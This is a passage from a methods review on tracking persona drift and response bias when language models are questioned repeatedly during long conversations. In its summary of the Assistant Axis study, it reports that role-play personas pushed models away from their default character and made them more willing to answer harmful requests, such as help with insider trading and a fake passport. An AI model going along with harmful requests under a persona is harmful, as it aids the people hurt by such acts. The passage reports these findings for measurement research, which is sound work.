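| Shape Concern | 5.91 | 5.94 | +0.03 |
| Weight Concern | 5.90 | 5.92 | +0.02 |
| Global | 5.52 | 5.75 | +0.22 |

The global change is (0.74 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02) ÷ 4, or about 0.22. Almost all the change was in how strictly the simulated patients described controlling their food, but anyone who saw only the global number would conclude that they had become slightly more ill in general.

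The scale's maximum of 6 explains part of this pattern. Shape Concern started at 5.91, so it could rise by at most 0.09. But Eating Concern could have risen by 0.61 and rose by only 0.10, so the maximum doesn't explain why Restraint rose so much more.

Items that never vary make the problem worse. In a separate experiment with 50 independent runs per condition, 30% of item-condition combinations gave the same score in every run. The share was 42% for Weight Concern, 37% for Shape Concern and 23% for Restraint. If 30% of a scale's items are stuck at the maximum, a one-point rise in all the others raises the average by only 0.7. The experiment compared separate conversations, so it can't show whether the same items would stay stuck as one conversation went on.

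Some subscales also reflected the persona better than others. Differences between the five patients explained 47% of the variance in Restraint but only 3% in Shape Concern, where the models gave nearly every patient a score close to the maximum. This is a reason to track concrete behaviours rather than general attitudes. Stable scores can also be wrong, since the six models in this experiment scored on average 0.7 to 1.8 points above the real patients.

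Averaging across models can hide change, just as averaging across subscales does. In the no-persona conversations of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the mean self-report rose by only 0.4 points, but Gemini's rose by 3.2 and Llama's fell by 2.5. Each model had at most 20 conversations, so some of this movement may be chance. Still, "no change on average" is a poor reason to drop a construct from the list.

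### Departures from the default character

A model given no persona may not answer as its default character. Haase and colleagues gave four models the food questions and the questionnaire without a persona. GPT 5.4 scored zero in 47 of 50 runs, while Gemini averaged 5.45 out of 6. When the researchers told the models to play a healthy 25-year-old woman, all four averaged between 0.00 and 0.27. Without an assigned persona, some of the models had apparently made up a narrator to suit the topic.

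In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, instead of using questionnaires. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of a network produces as the model processes text. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the default assistant from other characters.

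They began with 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role they wrote five prompts and asked the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations to get one vector for each role. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference:

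v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

A reply's position on the axis is its projection onto v, meaning how far its activations extend in that direction. In an invented example with only two activations, suppose the assistant averages (3, 1) and the roles average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the position. A reply with activations (2, 5) lies at 2, halfway between the roles at 1 and the assistant at 3.

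Two checks suggest that the axis captures something real. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, and in all three models it was close to this axis, with the assistant near one end. They also added or subtracted the axis while the models were writing. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human life or another identity, and pushing it towards that end made it less likely to obey prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers.

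Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. All three tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

A model stayed in its default character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. It shifted away when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it describe what being an AI feels like, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or asked for a particular literary voice.

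The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis. This suggests that the position reflects the current message more than damage that builds up over the conversation. But the two are hard to separate, because what a user writes depends on the earlier turns.

This finding complicates the use of a questionnaire, because the questionnaire becomes the latest message. A request to rate 20 statements is a bounded task, much like the requests that kept models in their default character, so it might return a model to that character before it answers the first item. Lu and colleagues didn't test questionnaires, but this possibility is a reason to have observers rate the last ordinary reply before each checkpoint.

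Distance from the default character is also different from harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues put Qwen into various roles before asking it a harmful question. Replies further from the default assistant character tended to precede more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A questionnaire therefore needs separate items for whether a model has left its default character and for what it is willing to do.

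The three models are small by current standards and ran without extended reasoning, and the users were simulated, so today's leading models may well shift in different conversations and by different amounts. Lu and colleagues also note that a single linear direction probably misses part of the assistant character.

### End states in long conversations

Some conversations between models end up similar whatever the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic so that the topic wouldn't dominate the comparison.

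Replies from different models started close together and moved apart over the debate, with each model ending in its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the mathematical term for a state that a system tends to settle into. They measured the separation of model A's final replies from those of its nearest neighbour with

S(A) = smallest d²(A, B) ÷ W(A)

where d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between the final replies of models A and B, and W(A) is the spread of model A's final replies around their own centre. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take this as evidence of separate regions.

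This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two groups that overlap completely and have equal spread would still score 2. The average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't fall below 1. The repeated debates are better evidence, because selected models returned to similar regions in three repetitions, and models still separated when both speakers had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Even so, a distinct position at turn 20 doesn't show that the conversation had stopped moving.

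A 2025 report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a more striking end state. In Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with very little vocabulary. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, and these conversations had no human user to change the subject.

A model's conversation partner can also affect how it changes. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew others towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. They also cite Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that models in simulated debates drifted towards their own built-in biases whatever view they had to defend. If one model plays the user, researchers should therefore score both speakers. Otherwise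 they can't tell whether a model is settling into its own habits or copying its partner.

### Gradual drift, sudden shifts and returns

Measuring a model at two points in a conversation can show that it changed, but not how. A score that falls from 4 to 2 between turn 10 and turn 40 may have declined steadily or dropped at a single message. If the score is 4 at both turns, it may still have been different for many turns in between.

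In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen shifted suddenly and later returned. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen's replies began far from the assistant end. After several requests for ordinary explanations, the replies moved back into the assistant range. Qwen had been answering the user's unethical questions, but it refused the next one, about obtaining a fake passport, in half of the runs. Checkpoints only before the first message and after the last explanation would have missed most of the shift and return.

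When checkpoints come every d turns, the chance that one falls within an excursion of L turns is L ÷ d, if L is smaller than d. With checkpoints every ten turns, for example, a four-turn emotional exchange has a 40% chance of being measured while it lasts.

Measuring at regular intervals can also mislead when something else in the conversation recurs regularly. Leins and colleagues repeated the full persona description after turns 8, 16 and 24, each time for the next reply only. Ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points across the intervals that contained a repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 across the others, although the others include the steep initial decline. A researcher who measured only at turns 12, 20 and 28, just after each repetition, would have recorded much higher ratings than one who measured only at turns 8, 16 and 24.

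Averaging over many conversations can also make sudden shifts look gradual. Suppose four conversations each drop suddenly from 4 to 2, at turns 10, 20, 30 and 40 respectively. Their average falls steadily from 4 to 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and finally 2.0, although no single conversation changed gradually. The smooth declines in the persona studies could include sudden drops like these, so researchers need to plot each conversation separately before calling a change gradual.

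A researcher who saves the transcripts can add checkpoints afterwards. If the scores at turns 8 and 40 differ, the researcher can branch from turn 24, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five extra checkpoints narrow the gap from 32 turns to one. This works only if there was one clear shift, the scores are precise enough to reveal it, and the same version of the model is still available.

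### A list of changes to track

Few studies need every construct in the table below. Someone building a simulated patient needs the first two rows most, while someone studying how chatbots respond to distressed users needs the rows on default character, agreement and harmful requests. None of these researchers compared different spacings between measurements, so the spacings in the last column are based on design reasoning. They count each message from either side as a turn, and the longest conversation in these studies had only 28 turns.

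| Documented change | Construct | Observable sign | Suitable checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assigned persona fades (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues; Leins and colleagues) | Strength of each assigned behaviour | Replies show fewer of the assigned behaviours, such as losing track of a task | After the first reply, every 2 turns to turn 12, then every 4 to 8 |
| One part of a persona grows stronger (Haase and colleagues) | A separate score for each part | More mentions of one behaviour, such as strict food rules | After each topic, with topics in random order |
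| The model leaves its default character (Lu and colleagues) | Distance from the usual assistant role | Claims of human experience or a special bond with the user; theatrical language | Just before and after a change of topic, then every 2 to 4 turns |
| The model returns to its default character (Lu and colleagues) | Distance from the usual assistant role | The model describes itself as an AI again | After the first practical request and again 4 turns later |
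| The model supports a user's false beliefs (a case in Lu and colleagues) | Uncritical agreement | Doubts that the model raised earlier disappear | Every 4 turns, and after each time the user pushes back |
| The model accepts harmful requests (Lu and colleagues) | Willingness to help with harm | Answers to a fixed test question in a branch | At the same turns as distance from the assistant role |
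| Conversations settle into an end state (Ko and Geiping) | Variety and style of replies | Repeated phrases, shrinking vocabulary, comments on the conversation itself | Every 5 turns, with at least three near the end to see whether movement has stopped |
| The model takes on its partner's style (Ko and Geiping) | Similarity to the partner | Habits that only the partner showed at first | Every 5 turns, for both speakers |

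## Writing the items

Each row in that table needs several items, and human questionnaires supply few that fit. Researchers have built item pools for language models in several ways. *LMLPA* reworded human items. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items about documented model behaviour. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, replaced statements with thousands of single words.

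| Method | Sample item | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy?" | A sentence with "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and a reason |
| New items | "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." | A number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
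| Single words | work | "Comedy" or "tragedy" |

### Rewording human items

The question about sadness replaced a human item that describes the respondent as "depressed, blue". *LMLPA* turned all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into open questions about text in this way, drawing on research into how personality shows in people's language. Five psychologists then reviewed the questions, and one replaced a question about contradictory instructions, meant to measure a forgiving nature, with a question about staying kind when the user is rude, which anyone can check by reading the replies.

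Other rewordings worked less well. "Does things efficiently" became "To what extent do you utilise your training dataset to answer questions efficiently?" Neither a model nor a reader of its replies can observe how the model uses its training data.

The reworded questions got more consistent answers than the original inventory in a test that reversed the order of the answer words. Agreement between the two orders was 0.73 for the new version and 0.40 for the original, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the new version also replaced the numbered options with free text, so the gain may come from the format rather than the wording.

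Rewording a human inventory also limits the item pool to what that inventory covers. The Big Five Inventory has no item about refusing harmless requests or adding unneeded disclaimers. The reworded items remain grouped under five human personality factors, which may not exist in models.

### Items from documented model behaviour

Contreras started from tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models. After merging two that overlapped, he had 12 candidate behaviours: agreeing with users, following instructions literally, confidence, refusal, verbosity, hedging, creativity, dwelling on worst cases, apologising, taking initiative, warmth and self-disclosure. For each he wrote 20 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios, for a total of 240 direct items and 60 scenario items.

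Contreras used six principles to word the items. The items describe observable tendencies, avoid words for human feelings, and avoid absolutes such as "always". They don't ask a model to admit a fault, because an item about doing something "unnecessarily" tends to get the same denial from every model. They don't compare the model with other models, and they use mild wording where possible. Contreras didn't test these principles against alternatives, and a few items break them. For example, he lists "comfortable" as a word to avoid, but one item in the final instrument begins "I am comfortable saying".

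In March 2026, he gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. That makes 225,000 answers, each from a fresh conversation.

### From 240 items to 100

The analysis then ran as follows.

1. Contreras set the scenarios aside, because a choice among four replies isn't comparable with a rating of agreement. He used runs 1 to 15 to find the factors and kept runs 16 to 30 to check them.
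2. Each model supplied 15 rows of 240 answers, or 375 rows in total. He gave each row a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once.
3. A program looked for loadings that would reproduce the correlations between items as closely as possible. For example, two items that load 0.8 and 0.5 on the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.
4. The program then rotated the factors, which means re-expressing the same solution so that each item loads mainly on one factor. The method he chose lets the factors correlate.
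5. The study plan called for parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more than factors from random data would. It suggested 19, many of them with three or fewer strong items. Contreras departed from the plan, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five as the most repeatable and easiest to interpret.
6. He kept an item if its main loading was at least 0.40 and its loadings on all other factors were below 0.30. One hundred items passed.

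| Scale | Items | Alpha | Congruence | Sample item | Effect of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.972 | 0.976 | "I treat each interaction as a single question-and-answer exchange." | lowers the score |
| Deference | 26 | 0.974 | 0.973 | "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question." | lowers the score |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.936 | 0.968 | "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse." | raises the score |
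| Boldness | 10 | 0.930 | 0.957 | "I take creative risks in my responses even when a conventional answer is available." | raises the score |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.940 | 0.961 | "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer." | raises the score |

The factors cut across the 12 behaviours that Contreras had started with. The 29 Responsiveness items alone come from seven of them.

The selection also undid the balance between forward- and reverse-keyed items. In Contreras's published scoring key, each of the five scales has all its items keyed in the same direction, though he warns of this only for Boldness and Verbosity. Agreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness items lowers the score, whether the item is about following instructions exactly as stated or treating them as a starting point. A model that strongly disagreed with all 100 statements would score 5 on Responsiveness and Deference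 and 1 on the other three scales. The scales may therefore partly measure how readily a model agrees with statements in general.

### What congruence, alpha and fit show

Split-half congruence compares an item's loadings in one half of the runs with its loadings in the other. With a and b as the two lists of loadings for one factor, Tucker's coefficient is

φ = Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in one half and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in the other give a congruence of 0.94 ÷ 0.948, or about 0.99. Researchers usually treat factors with a congruence of 0.95 or more as the same, and all five factors met that threshold. This rules out random variation between runs as the source of the factors. It is weak evidence for anything more, because both halves came from the same models, whose scale scores correlated at 0.965 or above between the halves.

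The alphas show that models which agree with one item on a scale tend to agree with the others. By the standardized formula, 29 items with an alpha of 0.972 have an average correlation of about 0.54, so the high value doesn't come from the number of items alone. But Contreras picked the items for their high loadings, which raises alpha, and a general habit of agreeing would also raise it on scales whose items are all worded in the same direction.

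Global fit concerns whether five factors can account for all the correlations among the 100 items. The comparative fit index (CFI) is

CFI = 1 − (misfit of the factor model ÷ misfit of a model in which no items correlate)

Contreras had set 0.90 as the minimum for the comparative fit index (CFI). The strict version of his model, in which each item loads on only one factor, reached 0.528. A looser version, which lets items load on several factors, reached 0.646, leaving about a third of the baseline misfit unexplained. Another index, RMSEA, was acceptable at 0.072, but it spreads the misfit over the thousands of correlations among 100 items, so it can be low even when the total misfit is large. Contreras notes that the CFI tends to fall as scales get longer. With only six items per factor, the strict model reached 0.813, still below his minimum. The 100 items probably contain smaller clusters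 that the five scores hide, so a researcher tracking change would do better to plot those clusters, or single items, than to rely on five averages.

None of these figures measures change within a model. Contreras also calculated alpha within each model, treating its 30 runs as 30 subjects. All but three of the 125 values were below 0.5, and many were negative. Such low values should be expected from this design because every answer came from its own conversation, so the seventh run of one item and the seventh run of another share only a number. It is therefore unknown whether scores on the items of one scale would rise and fall together during a conversation.

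### Twenty-five models against 240 items

Contreras used 25 models to estimate the correlation between each pair of the 240 items, or 28,680 correlations in total. If the items were unrelated and the models independent, about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 1,400, would still have correlations above 0.40 or below −0.40 by chance, and more runs of the same 25 models wouldn't reduce that number.

The models aren't independent either, because models from the same developer share much of their training. Four came from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and two from DeepSeek. Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor in every run, but without OpenAI's models, the congruence of Verbosity fell to 0.611. GPT-5.4 Nano may be responsible for much of that drop, because its Verbosity score was 3.7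 standard deviations below the average, while the next lowest was 1.5 below.

Contreras doesn't claim that the five factors would hold for a different set of models, and several developers have since released newer models. For tracking, his wording principles and individual items are more useful than the five scales.

### Ratings and scenarios

Each scenario item describes a user's request and offers four replies, graded by how strongly they show the behaviour. Here is an invented one for verbosity:

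A user asks for three tips on sleeping better. I would be most likely to give:

1. three tips
2. three tips with a sentence of explanation
3. three tips with a paragraph of background
4. three tips, background and an offer to plan an evening routine

The 25 models' rankings on the self-ratings did not help predict their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.067 across the 12 behaviours. If the two formats measured the same behaviour, a model that rated itself as wordy should also pick the longer replies.

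Contreras takes this as evidence that the two formats engage different response processes. A rating requires a general self-description, which a habit of agreeing can affect. In a scenario, the respondent chooses between concrete replies in shuffled order, so agreeing isn't an option. Problems with the scores may also contribute. Each behaviour has only five scenarios, so its scenario score depends heavily on the situations chosen. The 20 direct items for a behaviour often loaded on different factors, so their average may mix several things. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the result, because if the true correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, the observed correlation would still be about 0.31.

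The study can't show which format is closer to what models do, and the direct ratings barely tracked human judgements of the models' replies. Whichever format is used, it needs to stay the same throughout a trajectory.

### Thousands of single words

The Core Sentiment Inventory (CSI), by Ma and colleagues, has 5,000 common nouns and verbs in English and another 5,000 in Chinese, selected by how often they occur in training data and chat logs. They left out adjectives and adverbs, which tend to carry obvious feeling. In the standard procedure, a model receives 30 words at a time and quickly labels each one "comedy" or "tragedy". It goes through the whole list twice, in a different order each time.

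The instrument scores optimism as the share of words that the model labels "comedy" both times, pessimism as the share it labels "tragedy" both times, and neutrality as the share of remaining words. For GPT-4o in English, the scores were 0.479 (2,396 words), 0.273 (1,363 words) and 0.248 (1,241 words), respectively. GPT-4o linked "help" and "health" with comedy and "work" and "media" with tragedy.

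Neutrality therefore counts both words the model declined to label and words it labelled differently the second time. The scores also depend on the number of repetitions, and more repetitions would make the same model look less optimistic. If a model picks "comedy" for a word nine times in ten, it will pick it twice in two runs 81% of the time, but ten times in ten runs only 35% of the time.

The choice of labels matters even more. When Ma and colleagues used "good" and "bad" instead, GPT-4o's pessimism fell from 0.27 to 0.09, partly because it declined to label many more of the words. Llama 3.1's optimism rose from 0.45 to 0.74. The models they tested are all old, but newer ones would need the same check.

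To test validity, Ma and colleagues had each model write 600 stories from sets of five words, and varied how many of the five that model had linked with tragedy. Another model rated the stories as sadder when the sets had more "tragedy" words, with correlations above 0.85. In one example, the words included "tears" and "warning", which would lead most writers to a sad story. The test varied the words while keeping the model the same, so it doesn't show that a model with a high pessimism score writes sadder stories in general.

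Unlike a personality scale, the CSI measures the emotional tone of a model's word associations, and none of its items concern how the model behaves with a user. In a long conversation about a bereavement, the topic alone might make the model more likely to associate "hospital" or "letter" with tragedy, even if its manner stayed the same.

Its size is still attractive for repeated measurement, because a researcher could draw 100 new words at each checkpoint and never repeat one. But a score from only 100 words is imprecise. At an optimism score of 0.48, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100), or 0.05, so the smallest detectable change between two checkpoints is about 0.14.

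### Items that can register change

A non-exhaustive literature search found no instrument validated for repeated use within one conversation. The studies that measured models repeatedly during conversations, such as the ADHD and eating-disorder simulations, used human clinical scales. Contreras and *LMLPA* tested model-specific items, but not within an ongoing conversation. Contreras started a new conversation for each item, and *LMLPA* sent each question separately. The rules below are therefore based on design reasoning, although some build on Contreras's principles.

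Each item should cover a fixed stretch of the current conversation, such as the model's last three replies. Contreras asked models to rate how well each statement described their "typical behavior", so that instruction has to change too. The wording "in this conversation" is too broad to show a recent change quickly. If a model apologised in none of its first 20 replies and in all of the next five, apologies would appear in 20% of its replies overall but in all of the last three. An item about the last three replies would therefore show the shift much sooner.

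Items about recent replies can't be answered before the first message, because there are no replies yet. A baseline taken then needs items about the next reply, such as "In my next reply, I would add a warning." The answers are predictions, so their scores belong in a separate series.

Each item should describe behaviour that is visible in the text, so that an observer can rate the same statement from the same three replies and the researcher can compare that rating with the self-report. Many of Contreras's items begin with a condition, such as the user pointing out an error. That works for a general tendency, but the condition may not occur in a given stretch of conversation. Such items need a "did not arise" option, and the researcher should record how often the model picks it.

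Statements that every model accepts or rejects leave scores little room to move in one direction. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on Deference, where agreement lowers the score, so their average agreement with those statements was between 4.02 and 4.99 out of 5. Such items can register a fall in agreement but hardly any rise. However, small differences between models are no reason to drop an item if its scores have room to move both ways. A suitable pilot would use conversations written to increase the behaviour and others written to reduce it, to select the items whose scores respond to both.

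### Three trait items rewritten

The trait items below come from Contreras's final instrument. The state versions are untested.

| Trait item | State version |
|---|---|
| "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer." | Most of my last three replies ended with a caveat or disclaimer. |
| "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse." | If the user's next request were borderline, I would decline it. |
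| "I am more concerned with being accurate than with being agreeable." | In my last three replies, I questioned at least one thing the user said. |

The item about caveats already describes something visible, so only the time frame changes, from "tend to" to "most of my last three replies". A reader can then check the answer against those replies. If a program can count the caveats, the count measures the behaviour better, and the item mainly shows whether the model describes its own replies accurately.

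The refusal item states a preference between two kinds of mistake. The new version instead describes a single action at this point in the conversation. It also works at the baseline, since it doesn't depend on earlier replies. "Borderline" is vague, and a model might read it differently after 40 turns. Describing one particular request would fix the meaning, but the item would then cover only that case.

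The item about accuracy needed the most work. "Concerned" refers to an inner state, and few models would answer that they don't value accuracy. The statement also compares two qualities, so a change in the answer could reflect a change in either one. The new version keeps one visible act and drops the flattering word. It needs the "did not arise" option because the user may have said nothing worth questioning. The edit may also change what the item measures. Contreras wrote the original to measure agreeing with users, but in his analysis it ended up on the Guardedness scale.

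Each state item should exist in several versions, so that a quirk of one sentence doesn't decide the score. For the first item, they could be:

- Most of my last three replies ended with a caveat or disclaimer.
- I closed at least two of my last three replies with a warning or a limitation.
- At least two of my last three replies ended without any caveat. (reverse-keyed)

Different versions of an item may not be interchangeable. If the second version scores 0.3 points higher than the first at the same checkpoint, a researcher who uses the first at turn 10 and the second at turn 40 will record a 0.3-point rise even if the model hasn't changed. Asking every version in separate branches from the same checkpoints would reveal such differences before the main study. Contreras ran no controlled test of paraphrases, so the size of these differences is unknown even for his original items.

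## Telling a change in the model from a change in how it uses the scale

Suppose a model agrees more strongly with statements about its own caution at turn 40 than at turn 10. It may have become more cautious, or it may have started to pick higher numbers whatever the statement. The second would be a change in response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option regardless of content. If every item is worded so that agreement indicates caution, either change raises the score, and researchers can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

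In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used reverse-keyed items to separate a model's traits from how it uses the scale. They compared different models, but the same arithmetic works for two checkpoints in one conversation.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues model a single answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

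where m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the bias and e is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. When tracking a conversation, θ stands for the model's state at one checkpoint.

Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. Leaving out the noise, the model gives

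F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves F and R in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Subtracting R from F therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait estimate = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

bias estimate = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

Here are invented figures for a caution questionnaire with a midpoint of 3.

| Checkpoint | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
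|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Turn 40 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The model is no more cautious at turn 40, but it picks higher numbers. A questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items would show a false 0.3-point rise in caution.

In an instrument with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the ordinary score after flipping is the same as the trait estimate. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so an unbalanced instrument removes only part of the bias. With the figures above, the ordinary scores would be:

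| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score, turn 10 | Score, turn 40 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.80 | 4.10 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 3.70 | 3.85 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 100% | 3.40 | 3.10 | −0.30 |

This is a problem for Contreras's five scales because each is keyed in one direction. A model that only began to agree more would score as more guarded, bolder and wordier, and as less responsive and less deferential, which could easily be mistaken for a change of character.

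### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory, and a set of questionnaires and gambling-style tasks about risk-taking. Counting each scale or task separately, they had 29 instruments, five for personality and 24 for risk. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ten were proprietary. For comparison, they had inventory answers from 20,993 people.

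They first looked at how F and R vary together across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F should have a low R, which gives a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation should be positive. Across the five personality scales it ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. With ρ as this correlation, the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias is

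bias share = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 when they were excluded.

The share of variance due to bias depends on how much the trait varies as well as on the size of the bias, so a high share doesn't by itself mean that the bias is large. A bias with a standard deviation of 0.4 accounts for about 85% of the variance if the trait's standard deviation is 0.17, but only 10% if it is 1.2. Alignment training may have made models' traits similar, which would raise the share.

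The bias favoured high numbers in some models and low numbers in others. Earlier studies also disagree about its direction. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all leaned towards agreement. That paper's measure equals 2b in the notation above, so its values of 0.6 to 1.5 correspond to a bias of 0.3 to 0.75 points. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun (2025) tested models on 37,975 question variations and found a lean towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency.

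Researchers can't subtract one standard correction from every model's scores. Borrowing a correction from another questionnaire is also risky, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more consistent within a questionnaire than across questionnaires and tasks. Each scale therefore needs its own reverse-keyed items.

Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight models. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Across the instruments that had enough items of both kinds, their average bias was about half that of the open-weight models but still more than twice that of the average human respondent. The human average is a demanding standard because opposite biases in different people cancel out. Ten models are also too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat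 these results as descriptive.

A smaller bias makes it safer to compare models. When tracking one model, the size of the bias matters less than whether it changes, because a constant bias cancels out in the difference between two checkpoints. Meyer and colleagues didn't measure models at successive points in a conversation, so their results can't show whether a model's bias stays stable over 40 turns.

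### How bias produces a high alpha

Alpha rises when items correlate, whatever the reason. If a group of models differs only in bias, any two of ten forward-keyed items will correlate, say at 0.6, because a model that favours high numbers picks them on both. By the standardized formula, alpha is then 6 ÷ 6.4, or 0.94, although the items measure no trait.

Now suppose five of the ten items are reverse-keyed. Once their scores are flipped, items with the same keying still correlate at 0.6, but items with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. There are 20 same-keyed pairs and 25 opposite-keyed pairs, so the average correlation is −0.07 and alpha falls to −1.67. A share of variance can't be negative, so a value like this suggests that the items don't measure one thing in common.

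The real data resemble this extreme case. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. People's answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments.

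The instruments also differed in subject and format, so this wasn't a controlled experiment on keying. But the pattern held in all ten conditions Meyer and colleagues tried, which varied the order of the options, whether the model's context included earlier items, and how the researchers extracted the model's answers.

A habit of agreeing with items may have raised Contreras's alphas, but it can't explain all his results, because it would also have made all five scales correlate strongly. His Guardedness scale was almost unrelated to the other four.

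### Signs of shifting scale use within conversations

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, come closest to showing a shift of this kind. They had eight open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn, in a separate branch of the conversation, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". The average rating of each state rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points between the first and last turns.

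Martorell and Bianchi also measured each state with a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, happy replies from sad ones. The probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. Ratings of different states at the same turn tended to be high or low together, with an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores had an average correlation of −0.10.

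A growing preference for high numbers would produce this pattern, though Martorell and Bianchi don't make that claim. The probes may also miss part of what the ratings reflect. Also asking how sad or distracted the model was would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If the ratings of "happy" and "sad" both rose, the simplest explanation would be a change in how the model used the scale.

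Haase and colleagues scored their eating-disorder questionnaire as plain averages and described no reverse-keyed items, so the trait and bias estimates can't be calculated for the rise they found during conversations. But a uniform shift toward higher ratings should raise every subscale that has room to increase. Gemini's Eating Concern score had room but barely rose, so such a shift probably explains little of the much larger rise in its Restraint score.

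### Items that change meaning

Bias shifts the answers to all the items together, but a conversation can also change how a model interprets one of them. For example, an item might read "I closed at least two of my last three replies with a warning or a limitation." After 20 turns about medicine packaging, the model may take "warning" to mean the text on a label, and its answer may change even though it still ends its replies the same way.

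Sühr and colleagues apply measurement invariance to people and models. It can also be applied to a conversation by comparing checkpoints instead of groups. If an item's loading (how strongly the answer follows ξ, the thing measured) falls during the conversation, the same change in ξ produces a smaller change in the answer. If its intercept (the expected answer when ξ is zero) rises, the answer rises even though ξ has stayed the same.

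Invariance can fail over time in people too. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites Fried and colleagues (2016), who found that several widely used depression scales didn't measure the same thing in the same way on each occasion. A fall in the total score could therefore reflect a change in how patients read the items.

Researchers test invariance by fitting a series of factor models, each stricter than the last. *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being* describes the usual sequence.

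1. The same items belong to the same factor at every checkpoint, but loadings and intercepts may differ.
2. Each item's loading is the same at every checkpoint.
3. Each item's intercept is also the same at every checkpoint.

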